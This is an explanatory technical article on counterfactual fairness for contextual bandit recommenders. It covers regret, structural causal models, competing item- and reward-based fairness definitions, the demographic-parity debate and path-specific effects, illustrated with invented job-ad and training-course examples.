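# Counterfactual fairness in bandit and sequential recommenders

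## Bandit recommenders and counterfactuals: the background

A recommender system chooses which items to show a user, such as news stories, songs, products or job advertisements. A bandit recommender learns while it is in use. It shows an item, records the response, and uses that response when choosing for the next user. Counterfactual fairness is a standard for automated decisions that comes from the study of cause and effect. In its simplest form, it requires that a person be treated as they would have been if a protected attribute had been different. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or race, that ought not to affect the outcome. Since about 2021, a few researchers have tried to build bandit recommenders that meet this standard, drawing on the theory of bandit learning and causal modelling.

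### Learning from one response at a time

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, described the problem for a news module on Yahoo's front page. In each round, one user arrives. The system has a pool of articles, which bandit researchers call arms, after the slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that gave the field its name. It also has a list of numbers describing the user and each article, called the context, which makes this a contextual bandit. The system shows one article and receives a reward of 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. It then stores the context, the article and the reward, and revises its estimates before the next user arrives.

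A bandit recommender never collects users' responses to the articles it left out. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls this bandit feedback and contrasts it with the feedback available to an investor, who may buy only one stock in the morning but can see every stock's price change that evening.

A policy is the rule that turns a user's context into an item, or into probabilities over items. A contextual policy is useful because it can give different people different items. On a Yahoo dataset of more than 33 million events, Li and colleagues' method drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context. To motivate the idea, they remark that a male teenager is much more likely to be interested in an article on iPods than in one on retirement plans. This example relies on age and gender, which a fairness rule might protect.

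Companies now run bandit recommenders at scale. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri et al., 2025) describes one that has been live on Spotify's Home page since March 2025. Each arm is a mix of content with set shares of music and podcasts, and the reward is 1 if the user streams anything from the resulting page. The inputs include user demographics. In a live test, the bandit raised the rate at which podcast recommendations led to streams by 36.6%, and the rate for all content by 3.93%, compared with a method that relied on each user's last 90 days of listening. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) reports a contextual bandit deployed in online retail that selects and ranks the top seven recommendation modules on a page.

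### Exploration, confidence and regret

A system that always shows the item with the best record so far can keep showing an inferior one, because it gathers no evidence on the alternatives. It has to explore, which means sometimes showing an item that looks worse in order to learn about it. The crudest method is to explore at random in a small share of rounds, as Spotify's system does 1.5% of the time.

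Upper confidence bound methods explore more selectively. For each item the system computes an estimated reward and a confidence radius, a margin of error that shrinks as evidence accumulates, and it shows the item with the highest sum of the two. Slivkins uses the radius

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}},$$

where $T$ is the total number of rounds and $n$ is how often the system has shown the item. Take $T = 10{,}000$ and two items:

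| Item | Times shown | Clicks | Estimate | Radius | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 240 | 0.30 | 0.152 | 0.452 |
| B | 100 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.429 | 0.549 |

The rule picks B. B's observed click rate is much lower, but after 100 showings its true click rate could still be higher than A's. If users keep clicking B 12% of the time, then after 68 more showings its radius falls to 0.331, its upper bound drops just below A's, and the system goes back to A. An item can therefore be picked either because users click it often or because the system has little data on it.

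With contexts, the margin of error depends on the user as well as the item. Li and colleagues assumed that an item's expected reward is a weighted sum of the context features, and derived a margin that is larger when fewer earlier viewers resembled the current user. Suppose gender is the only feature, entered as one indicator for men and one for women, and the system has shown an item to 99 men and 3 women. The margin is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{99+1} = 0.1$ for a man and $1/\sqrt{3+1} = 0.5$ for a woman, where the extra 1 comes from a term that stabilises the estimate. If the estimated click rates are equal, the item gets a bigger bonus when the user is a woman. Gender can thus change a recommendation before there is any evidence that men and women differ in taste.

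Researchers score these methods by regret, the reward lost over all rounds compared with a stated best policy. In the simplest case, with no context, the comparison is with always showing the best item:

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the true average reward of the best item, and $\mu(a_t)$ is the true average reward of the item shown in round $t$. If the estimates in the table were right, the 68 extra showings of B would add $68 \times (0.30 - 0.12) \approx 12$ clicks of regret. With contexts, regret compares the item shown with the best item for each user who arrives.

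A useful method has regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per round tends to zero. Slivkins shows that exploring only at the start gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, while methods that adjust exploration to the results so far reduce it to order $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is the difference between 10,000 lost clicks and 1,000.

Regret depends only on reward, so a policy that uses gender will score well if gender helps to predict clicks. To determine whether gender affected a particular user's recommendations, we also need a claim about what that user's profile would have looked like if their gender had been different.

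### Structural causal models and the three steps

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes its tools for counterfactual claims from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model has observed variables, unobserved background variables (often called noise), and one equation for each observed variable that computes its value from its direct causes and the noise. The causal graph shows these equations as arrows from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value, as when an experimenter assigns a treatment at random. A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for a particular person under an intervention, with that person's noise unchanged.

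An invented platform that recommends job advertisements shows how this works. Let $A$ be 1 for men and 0 for women. Let $U$ be a user's interest in engineering jobs, which nobody observes and which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 7, for men and women alike. Let $X$ be the number of engineering advertisements the user clicked last year, and $Y$ the chance that the user clicks one today:

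$$X = U + 2A, \qquad Y = 0.1\,U.$$

An earlier version of the platform showed men more of these advertisements, so a man has two more past clicks than a woman with the same interest. In the graph, arrows run from $A$ and $U$ to $X$, and from $U$ to $Y$.

Consider a woman with three past clicks, and what would have held had she been a man. Pearl's procedure has three steps.

1. Infer the noise ("abduction"). Since $3 = U + 0$, her interest is $U = 3$.
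2. Change the attribute ("action"). Set $A = 1$ and leave $U$ alone.
3. Recompute ("prediction"). Now $X = 3 + 2 = 5$ and $Y = 0.3$.

She would have had five past clicks instead of three, and the same 30% chance of clicking today. Comparing her with an actual man with three past clicks gives a misleading answer, because his interest is only 1.

The first step is this easy only because the equation for $X$ can be solved for $U$. If several values of the noise fit the profile, abduction gives a probability for each. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same steps to a contextual bandit and assumes that the profile and the attribute together determine the noise. Otherwise the counterfactual profile would be random, and a policy that depends on it would not be well defined.

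The equations themselves are a bigger worry. Kusner and colleagues concede that assumptions of this kind are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable. Suppose the job platform's equations stay the same for women, but for men become $X = 10 - U$ and $Y = 0.1(8 - U)$. Men's past clicks still spread evenly from 3 to 9, and a man with $X$ past clicks still has a $0.1(X - 2)$ chance of clicking today, so no amount of click data could distinguish the two models. Yet under the new one, the woman with three past clicks would, as a man, have had seven, and a 50% chance of clicking. Only the background belief that a change of gender would not reverse a person's interests rules this out.

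### Counterfactual fairness for a prediction

Kusner and colleagues wrote their definition for a predictor $\hat{Y}$, the output of a trained model, which they keep distinct from the true outcome $Y$. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every profile $X = x$ and attribute value $A = a$,

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big)$$

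for every possible prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$ the attribute could take. The subscript $A \leftarrow a'$ marks the intervention that sets the attribute to $a'$. Both sides condition on the person as they actually are, which is the abduction step, so the equation compares one individual across two versions of the world. A guarantee about averages would be weaker. It could hold, they point out, while half the population suffered strong discrimination and the other half gained from it.

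For a predictor to be counterfactually fair, it is enough that it uses only quantities that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or through other variables. On the job platform, the interest $U$ is the only such quantity, so the prediction $0.1\,U$ is counterfactually fair. It gives the woman with three past clicks a score of 0.3 and a man with three past clicks a score of 0.1. Their scores should differ despite their identical click records, because two of the man's clicks came from the way the old platform treated men.

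### Why deleting the attribute does not work

Deleting the gender column and training on everything else, which Kusner and colleagues discuss as "fairness through unawareness", fails on the job platform because past clicks carry the effect of gender into the score. Users with three past clicks are, in equal numbers, women with interest 3, who click 30% of the time, and men with interest 1, who click 10% of the time. A system that sees only past clicks learns the average, 0.2. Users with five past clicks are women with interest 5 and men with interest 3, whose average is 0.4. A woman with three past clicks therefore gets a score of 0.2. Had she been a man, she would have had five past clicks and a score of 0.4, although her real chance of clicking is 0.3 either way. If the platform also has a general advertisement that everyone clicks 25% of the time, it shows her that one, but it would have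 shown her the engineering job had she been a man.

Restoring the gender column fixes this case, because the system can then recover her interest exactly from gender and past clicks, and it predicts 0.3 for her in both worlds. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with a car insurance example, in which drivers of one race prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. A linear model that uses only the car's colour is unfair, and adding race makes it fair.

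Including the attribute doesn't always make predictions counterfactually fair either. Suppose men were more likely to click than women with the same interest, so that $Y = 0.1\,U + 0.1\,A$. The full model would then predict 0.3 for the woman and 0.4 for her male counterpart. A counterfactually fair system has to use the attribute to work out the interest and then base its prediction on the interest alone, which is awkward for any company that avoids collecting the attribute.

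Kusner and colleagues tested counterfactual fairness on survey records of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, an entrance exam and earlier grades. One of their fair models estimated a hidden "knowledge" variable assumed to affect all the scores. Another used only the parts of the exam score and earlier grades that race and sex did not predict.

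| Model | Prediction error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| Race and sex deleted | 0.894 |
| Fair, hidden knowledge variable | 0.929 |
| Fair, unexplained part of scores | 0.918 |

They then simulated changing the students' race, which shifted the predictions of the full model and, to a lesser extent, those of the model without race and sex. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex had only a weak effect on the scores. The simulation assumed that their own knowledge model was correct, so it indicates how ordinary methods behave under that assumption but does not test it. The loss of accuracy from fairness was small here, with the better of the two fair models making about 5% more error than the full model.

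The same mechanism can arise in systems that decide repeatedly. Wang and colleagues studied a programme for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, an algorithm chose between a short automated call, a longer recorded call and a 20-minute call with a live counsellor, based partly on the pain patients reported. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, despite greater sensitivity to pain. An algorithm without access to ethnicity could still treat the lower reports as lower need and give those patients fewer live calls.

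### From predictions to bandits

Huang, Zhang and Wu (2021), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit*, applied counterfactual fairness to recommenders that learn from their users. Most earlier work on fair bandits had protected the arms, for instance by requiring that a less qualified job applicant never have a better chance of selection than a more qualified one. Huang and colleagues instead protected users. They compared the expected reward a user would receive under different values of the protected attribute, and built an algorithm, F-UCB, that chooses only among items for which these rewards are close enough. *Identifying Best Fair Intervention* (2021) applies a similar criterion to the search for the single best arm. Chen, Tian and Quinn (2025), in *Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints*, extended the problem to yes-or-no rewards such as clicks.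 *A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), also by Chen, Tian and Quinn, splits the attribute's influence into direct, indirect and spurious effects. The newest of these papers, from October 2026, is *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* by Huh, Bae and Lee. Their review of related work names only four earlier papers that bring causal fairness into sequential decisions. It omits at least two, *Identifying Best Fair Intervention* and the work of Wang and colleagues, but the field is small even with these included.

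Huh and colleagues also explain why the bandit version is harder than the law-school one. A bandit already lacks users' responses to items it did not show. Counterfactual fairness also depends on how a user would have responded to the shown item if the attribute were changed, and the log never contains that response. The system has to estimate it from other users' clicks while it is still learning which items people like.

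## Choosing what must not change with the protected attribute

Researchers have defined counterfactual fairness separately for the item a user sees and for the reward that follows, and a policy can meet one definition but not the other. Item-based counterfactual fairness requires that the user would have seen the same item, or had the same probability of seeing each item, if a protected attribute such as gender or race had been different. Reward-based counterfactual fairness requires that the expected reward from the recommendation would have been the same in that case, to within a fairness threshold $\tau$.

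In the formulas below, $a$ is an item, $S$ is the protected attribute, and $x$ is a user's full profile, including $S$. $x'$ is the profile the same user would have had with a different value of $S$. The policy shows item $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$, and the user's expected reward from it is $r(x,a)$.

### The same item

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, wrote an item-based definition for systems that show each user a list of the top $N$ items. A recommender meets it if, for every possible list $l$ and every other attribute value $s'$,

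$$P(L_{S \leftarrow s} = l \mid V = v, S = s) = P(L_{S \leftarrow s'} = l \mid V = v, S = s).$$

Here $L$ is the list and $V$ is the set of user features that the attribute does not affect. Users choose which attributes to protect, since one person may object to recommendations that depend on gender and another may care only about age.

The formula leaves out click history because gender can affect it. It therefore compares the mix of lists across everyone with the same $v$ and $s$. On the invented job platform, where past clicks depend on gender, the condition would hold as long as women as a group would see the same mix of lists had they been men, even though an individual woman's list might change.

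Wang and colleagues gave contextual bandits a tighter version that uses the whole profile:

$$\pi(a \mid x') = \pi(a \mid x) \quad \text{for every item } a \text{ and every other attribute value.}$$

The woman with three past clicks would have had five as a man, so the policy must give women with three clicks and men with five the same chance of seeing each advertisement. Wang and colleagues describe an existing method that does this by replacing each user's click count in the policy's input with estimates of the counts they would have had under every attribute value. It calculates each estimate by subtracting the average for the user's own group and adding the average for the group in question. Women on the platform average four past clicks and men six. The woman's new input is $(3-4+4,\ 3-4+6) = (3, 5)$, and a man with five clicks gets $(5-6+4,\ 5-6+6) = (3, 5)$. A policy given only these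 pairs therefore treats the two users the same. The method is exact here because being male adds two clicks for everyone.

### The same reward from the item

Huang and colleagues wanted users with similar profiles to benefit equally from recommendations, whatever items they saw. They measured the difference with a counterfactual gap. For a user with profile $x$, the gap of a policy is

$$\Delta_\pi = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a) \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x',a),$$

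and the policy is fair to that user if $|\Delta_\pi| \le \tau$.

The item probabilities $\pi(a \mid x)$ are the same in both sums. A real recommender would react to the changed profile and might show something else, which would put $\pi(a \mid x')$ in the second sum. Huang and colleagues keep the probabilities for the user's actual profile and change only the rewards. Their algorithms always show a single item, and for a single item the gap reduces to

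$$\Delta(x,a) = r(x,a) - r(x',a).$$

So the test applies to each item separately, and an item passes if it would have been worth about as much to this user under the other attribute value. Chen and colleagues write the gap this way from the start, as do Huh and colleagues, who define a user's fair items as those with $|\Delta(x,a)| \le \tau$. This form lets a learning algorithm check each item for each arriving user without working out what it would have shown that user in the counterfactual world.

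Huang and colleagues construct the counterfactual profile by changing the attribute and keeping the other features at their observed values, as do Chen and colleagues. Huang and colleagues note that this identifies the gap only if the attribute does not affect the rest of the profile; otherwise they can only bound it. Chen and colleagues classify their gap as a conditional average treatment effect, an average over users with the same recorded context, and distinguish it from Kusner and colleagues' measure. In Huh and colleagues' formula, the designer supplies the counterfactual profile.

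On the job platform, the choice of what to hold fixed changes the measured gap. The woman with three past clicks would have had the same 30% chance of clicking had she been a man, so her true gap is zero. If we switch only her gender and keep her click history, we compare her with men who have three past clicks and a 10% chance of clicking, and get a gap of 0.2.

### Four policies compared

Suppose there are four items, users differ only in gender, and the threshold is $\tau = 0.1$. The expected rewards are as follows.

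| Item | Men | Women | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

| Policy | Men receive | Women receive | Item-based | Reward-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 0.6 | 0.2 | passes | fails |
| B to everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | passes | passes |
| B to men, C to women | 0.5 | 0.5 | fails | passes |
| A to men, D to women | 0.6 | 0.6 | fails | fails |

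Showing A to everyone passes the item-based test, even though women get a third of the reward men get. A policy that shows B to men and C to women passes the reward-based test, but the two groups never see the same item. If B advertises management jobs and C advertises secretarial ones, that policy would be unacceptable even with equal click rates.

Showing A to men and D to women gives everyone 0.6, which is more than B gives anyone. Men and women benefit equally, as Huang and colleagues intended, but the policy fails their test. A man who sees A would have got only 0.2 from A as a woman, and the formula doesn't account for the system showing him D in that case. One can object that this policy sorts people by gender, but that is an argument for the item-based definition. For a designer who cares only about equal benefit, the policy's failure looks like a flaw in the formula.

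Huang and colleagues' formula gives another odd result for policies that randomise. If the system shows everyone A or D with equal probability, the gaps of $+0.4$ and $-0.4$ cancel and $\Delta_\pi = 0$, even though each item fails on its own. Chen and colleagues average the absolute gaps, which gives 0.4 here. The cancellation does not affect Huang and colleagues' results, since their algorithms do not randomise.

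The threshold also matters, since all four policies pass the reward-based test at $\tau = 0.4$. Huang and colleagues used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in their experiments. At 0.5, an item that a man clicks 60% of the time counts as fair even if he would have clicked it 10% of the time as a woman.

### Merit, group averages and similar users

Some definitions of fairness in bandits don't use a counterfactual about the user. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, apply a merit rule on behalf of sellers and video creators. Under this rule, a system may favour one item over another only if the favoured item's true expected reward for that user is strictly higher. In the four-item example, the merit rule reverses both verdicts on two of the policies. Recommending A to men and D to women satisfies the rule, because each group gets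 its best item. Recommending B to everyone violates it, because A has a higher expected reward for men and D has a higher one for women.

Huang, Labille and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits*, protected users, but at the level of group averages. Their illustration has two ninth-grade students, Alice and Bob, with the same grade average. A recommender shows them different educational videos, and the reward is 0.60 for Alice and 0.80 for Bob. By their definition a recommender is unfair if the expected average rewards of the privileged group ($+$) and the protected group ($-$) differ by more than $\tau$:

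$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\bar r^{+}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar r^{-}]\,\big| > \tau.$$

Their algorithm, Fair-LinUCB, builds on LinUCB, the method from the Yahoo news study. It adds a fairness bonus to each item's estimate and confidence radius:

$$\text{bonus}(a) = \frac{\gamma w}{2}\,(F_a + 1), \qquad F_a = -\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar r^{+} - \bar r^{-})\,(\bar r_a^{+} - \bar r_a^{-}).$$

Here $w$ is the smallest confidence radius among the items, $\gamma$ sets the weight on fairness, and $\bar r_a^{+}$ and $\bar r_a^{-}$ are the average rewards that item $a$ has produced in each group. $F_a$ is positive for items that have done better for the group that is behind. Suppose men are ahead, $w = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 3$. A video that has averaged 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women has $F_a = -0.2$ and gets a bonus of 0.12. A video with those averages reversed has $F_a = 0.2$ and gets a bonus of 0.18. The bonus shrinks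 with $w$ as data accumulate, and the regret bound keeps the same order as LinUCB's.

The bonus ignores the arriving user's gender. When men are ahead, men as well as women become more likely to see the videos that suit women, so the algorithm can close the gap by giving the leading group less. This happened in the paper's simulation, where students gained more from a speaker of their own gender. With 70 female and 30 male speakers, LinUCB gave women an average reward of 0.839 and men 0.802, while Fair-LinUCB with $\gamma = 3$ gave both 0.819. With equal numbers of male and female speakers, LinUCB gave men 0.824 and women 0.812, and Fair-LinUCB gave both 0.709. Closing that gap of 0.012 lowered each group's average reward by at least 0.1, though according to the paper a different $\gamma$ could have done better in that setting. In the 70–30 setting, deleting gender and the features most correlated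 with it reduced LinUCB's gap only from 0.037 to 0.035.

Equal group averages are also weak evidence of how the system treats any one user. When Huang and colleagues later ran Fair-LinUCB for 5,000 rounds, 2,053 of its recommendations had a counterfactual gap above 0.1.

A third family of rules compares individuals with each other. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, require a system to treat similar people similarly. With two items, let $p(x)$ be the probability of showing the first. For any two people with profiles $x_1$ and $x_2$,

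$$|p(x_1) - p(x_2)| \le L\,\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the probability may change with distance; mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. A lender under this rule cannot approve one applicant and reject another with a nearly identical financial profile. Near the cut-off it has to randomise.

What the Lipschitz rule requires depends on the measure of distance. If distance counts only past clicks, a woman and a man on the job platform with three clicks each must have the same chance of seeing the engineering advertisement, although her interest is 3 and his is 1. Counterfactual fairness instead matches her with a man who has five clicks. The Lipschitz rule also slows learning. With $d \ge 4$ profile features, Xue and colleagues' algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{T} + T^{(d-2)/(d-1)}$, and they prove that this rate is the best possible for one common distance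 measure. For ten features and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term is 1,000 and the second is about 215,000.

Hu and Rangwala (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits*, avoid choosing a distance between people. Their rule compares a person's outcome distribution with the distribution for the same features and the opposite attribute value, and requires the divergence between the two to be below a small $\varepsilon$. Their algorithm trains one bandit for each attribute value and subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward. They consider it an advantage that the rule needs no causal assumptions. But a system that never sees gender satisfies the rule perfectly, and on the job platform that system treated the woman with three clicks unfairly.

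### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity requires each decision to be equally common in every group. For a recommender, this means that equal shares of men and women see each item. It needs no causal model, but it constrains only each group's overall rate. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that satisfies parity by admitting women who faced fewer barriers and leaving out those who faced more. The causal modelling that counterfactual fairness requires is useful only if the two criteria differ.

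Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are essentially equivalent. They prove that counterfactual fairness implies parity when the hidden variables are independent of the attribute. If changing the attribute does not change anyone's distribution of predictions, then averaging over each group gives the same distribution for every group. For the converse, they take any predictor $\hat Y$ that satisfies parity and define the hidden variable as its output, $U = \hat Y$. Parity makes $U$ independent of the attribute, and a predictor that outputs $U$ does not change when the attribute does.

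This second proof only works if the designer is free to invent the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge this, citing an earlier result that a predictor satisfying parity need not be counterfactually fair once the causal model is specified.

Silva (2024), a co-author of the original definition, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that this freedom is the error, and that hidden variables should stand for real causes and come from domain knowledge. His counterexample uses a score with a bell-shaped distribution in each group. The predictor converts each score into standard deviations above or below the group's average, so its outputs have the same distribution in both groups and parity holds. The score a woman would have had as a man depends on the correlation $\rho$ between a person's scores under the two attribute values. Nobody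 can estimate $\rho$, because each person is observed under only one value.

If $\rho = 1$, a woman one standard deviation above the women's average would, as a man, be one standard deviation above the men's average, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If $\rho = 0.5$, she would on average be only half a standard deviation above the men's average.

The job platform is a simpler example. Suppose the system shows the engineering advertisement to women with at least four past clicks and men with at least six. Four-sevenths of each group see it, so parity holds. If being male adds two clicks, a woman with three clicks would have had five as a man, and she would miss the advertisement either way. Under the alternative model, in which changing a person's gender reverses their interest, she would have had seven clicks as a man and would have seen it. Both models fit the same data, but the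 policy is counterfactually fair only under the first.

Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simplest case, where the attribute shares no hidden causes with the rest of the profile and the predictor depends only on the hidden variables. Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions for this implication in an appendix, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for a model of university admissions without confounding. The implication can fail when a predictor uses features that are correlated with the attribute but not caused by it. Suppose most members of an ethnic minority come from one port city, and ethnicity does not cause birthplace in the model. A system that shows shipping jobs to people born there is counterfactually fair, because changing someone's ethnicity would not change their birthplace, but it shows those jobs to a much larger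 share of the minority than of other people.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that, in a model that draws fresh random noise for the counterfactual, counterfactual fairness is the same as parity among people who share the same value of a hidden variable. This is a finer condition than parity between whole groups.

Silva's argument is stronger for anyone who has a causal model they believe. Rosenblatt and Witter show that a predictor satisfying parity is counterfactually fair under some causal model, but the designer needs it to be fair under the model that describes the users. The claim that parity and counterfactual fairness are equivalent has still spread. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats it as established and, in the same passage, criticises counterfactual fairness for needing a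 causal graph. These two positions are inconsistent, because parity needs no graph.

The dispute also concerns only the item-based definition. In the four-item example, showing A to everyone satisfies parity but fails the reward-based test. Showing B to men and C to women passes the reward-based test but violates parity.

### Which definition to use

The item-based definition suits cases where the item is itself the opportunity, such as a job advertisement, a loan offer or a call with a live counsellor. It is also the safer choice when the recorded reward is someone else's gain. Chen and colleagues' main example is hiring, where the employer wants to raise productivity, and *Identifying Best Fair Intervention* considers a platform that maximises revenue. Equal expected revenue from a man and a woman does not show that they benefited equally. Clicks are only a slightly better measure of benefit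 than revenue.

The reward-based definition makes more sense when the item is a means to something measurable, as with lessons and learning gains. The item-based rule would permit showing everyone a video that teaches men well and women badly. But the reward-based formula in these papers would stop the system from giving each student the video that suits them best, if those videos work differently for men and women. To allow this, a designer has to put $\pi(a \mid x')$ in the second sum, which compares the user's reward with the reward they would have got from the system's own response to the changed profile. Fair-LinUCB compares the rewards users actually receive, but only as group averages.

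A protected attribute sometimes legitimately affects what is useful to a person, as with advertisements for maternity clothes. For such cases, *Fairness on Principal Stratum* (Li, 2025) proposes requiring counterfactual fairness only for individuals whose protected attribute has no causal effect on their outcome. Nobody can directly observe who these individuals are, so Li derives statistical bounds for checking whether an algorithm meets this standard.

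## Drawing the causal graph and deciding which paths count

Both definitions of counterfactual fairness compare a user with the same user under another value of the protected attribute. The two versions may differ in more than the attribute, because someone raised in another ethnic group might also have had different schooling, work and viewing habits. A designer who draws a causal graph assumes which features would have changed, and then has to decide which of those changes the recommender must correct for and which it may use.

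### The standard fairness graph

Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the standard fairness model to a graph with five kinds of variable.

| Symbol | Role | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Protected attribute | $M$, item, reward |
| $W$ | Confounders: features that share a hidden cause with the attribute | $M$, item, reward |
| $M$ | Mediators: features that the attribute affects | item, reward |
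| $a$ | Item shown | reward |
| $R$ | Reward | none |

Take an invented platform that recommends training courses. Let $S$ be 1 for members of the ethnic majority and 0 for the minority. The mediator $M$ is the number of courses a user has already taken, and $R$ is the user's chance of finishing a bookkeeping course, if the platform shows it:

$$M = 1 + S + \text{noise}, \qquad R = 0.3 + 0.2\,S + 0.1\,M.$$

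The noise is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Majority users have taken one more course on average, because their employers paid for more training, and each earlier course adds 0.1 to the chance of finishing this one. So the path from $S$ through $M$ to $R$ raises their average chance of finishing by $1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. The direct arrow from $S$ to $R$ adds another 0.2, perhaps because the lessons use examples familiar to the majority.

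Let $W$ be a confounder equal to 1 for users who grew up in the capital, which raises $R$ by 0.1. Because of past migration, 60% of majority users and 20% of minority users grew up there. Changing a person's ethnicity would not change where they grew up, but $W$ still widens the difference between the groups by $0.1 \times (0.6 - 0.2) = 0.04$. With $W$ included, majority users finish the course 76% of the time and minority users 42%, a difference of 0.34.

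### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) sets out a standard way to divide up such a difference. Write $R_{1,M_0}$ for the reward a user would have had with $S = 1$ but with the mediators they would have had under $S = 0$, and $R_0$ for the reward with $S = 0$ throughout. For minority users, with the item held fixed, the three effects are

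$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= \mathbb{E}[R_{1,M_0} \mid S=0] - \mathbb{E}[R_0 \mid S=0],\\
\text{indirect} &= \mathbb{E}[R_{0,M_1} \mid S=0] - \mathbb{E}[R_0 \mid S=0],\\
\text{spurious} &= \mathbb{E}[R_0 \mid S=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid S=0].
\end{aligned}$$

The direct and indirect effects are counterfactual because they condition on $S=0$, so they describe what would have happened to people who in fact belong to the minority. An ordinary causal effect averages over everyone. The spurious effect is the difference that remains when both groups are given the same attribute value. On the training platform, the direct effect is $0.62 - 0.42 = 0.2$, the indirect effect is $0.52 - 0.42 = 0.1$, and the spurious effect is $0.46 - 0.42 = 0.04$. They add up to the observed 0.34 because the equations are linear. With a nonlinear reward function, such as the logistic one Chen and colleagues use for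 clicks, the three effects generally do not sum to the observed difference.

Researchers disagree, often without saying so, about which paths to count. Kusner and colleagues' definition covers every path that starts at the attribute, which gives a gap of 0.3 here. Chen and colleagues (2025) switch the attribute and keep all the other recorded features as they are. This compares a minority user and a majority user who have each taken one course, and the gap is 0.2. Although their graph contains mediators, their fairness gap leaves out the path through them. Huang and colleagues also keep the other features as they are, but only if the attribute affects none of them. Here it affects earlier courses, so their method gives only a range for the gap.

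| Paths counted as unfair | Gap | $\tau = 0.15$ | $\tau = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0.20 | fails | passes |
| Through earlier courses only | 0.10 | passes | passes |
| Direct and through earlier courses | 0.30 | fails | fails |
| Both, plus the spurious difference | 0.34 | fails | fails |

At $\tau = 0.25$, the bookkeeping course passes if only the direct path counts and fails if the path through earlier courses counts too. Which paths should count cannot be settled with data, because it depends on who should be responsible for the difference in earlier training.

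The 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues measures fairness separately by the direct, indirect and spurious effects. It places several constraints on the learner, though the algorithm may violate them for a while as it learns. Separate limits matter when effects cancel. If the direct effect were $-0.1$ instead of 0.2, it would exactly offset the indirect effect, and the course would pass a test of the total effect at any threshold. The same course would fail a limit of 0.05 on each path. Whether it should fail is less clear, because a user's expected reward would be the same under either ethnicity.

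Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s are the usual example of a disputed path. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but within departments women did about as well as men or slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. Pearl's graph has an arrow from sex to admission and a path through choice of department, and he proposes reading the direct effect as intentional discrimination. A training platform could reason the same way and disclaim responsibility for earlier courses. That would be hard to defend if the platform's own past recommendations had given minority users fewer courses.

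*Causal Fairness Analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Bareinboim and Plecko, gives a procedure that uses such judgements. The designer exempts the variables that may legitimately carry group differences. The procedure then adjusts one group's records so that the remaining confounders, and then the remaining mediators, have the same distribution as in the other group. It always adjusts the outcome. Group membership then has no direct effect on the adjusted outcome, and any indirect or spurious effect that remains comes from the exempted variables. On the training platform, exempting earlier courses would leave the 0.1 in place and remove the 0.2.

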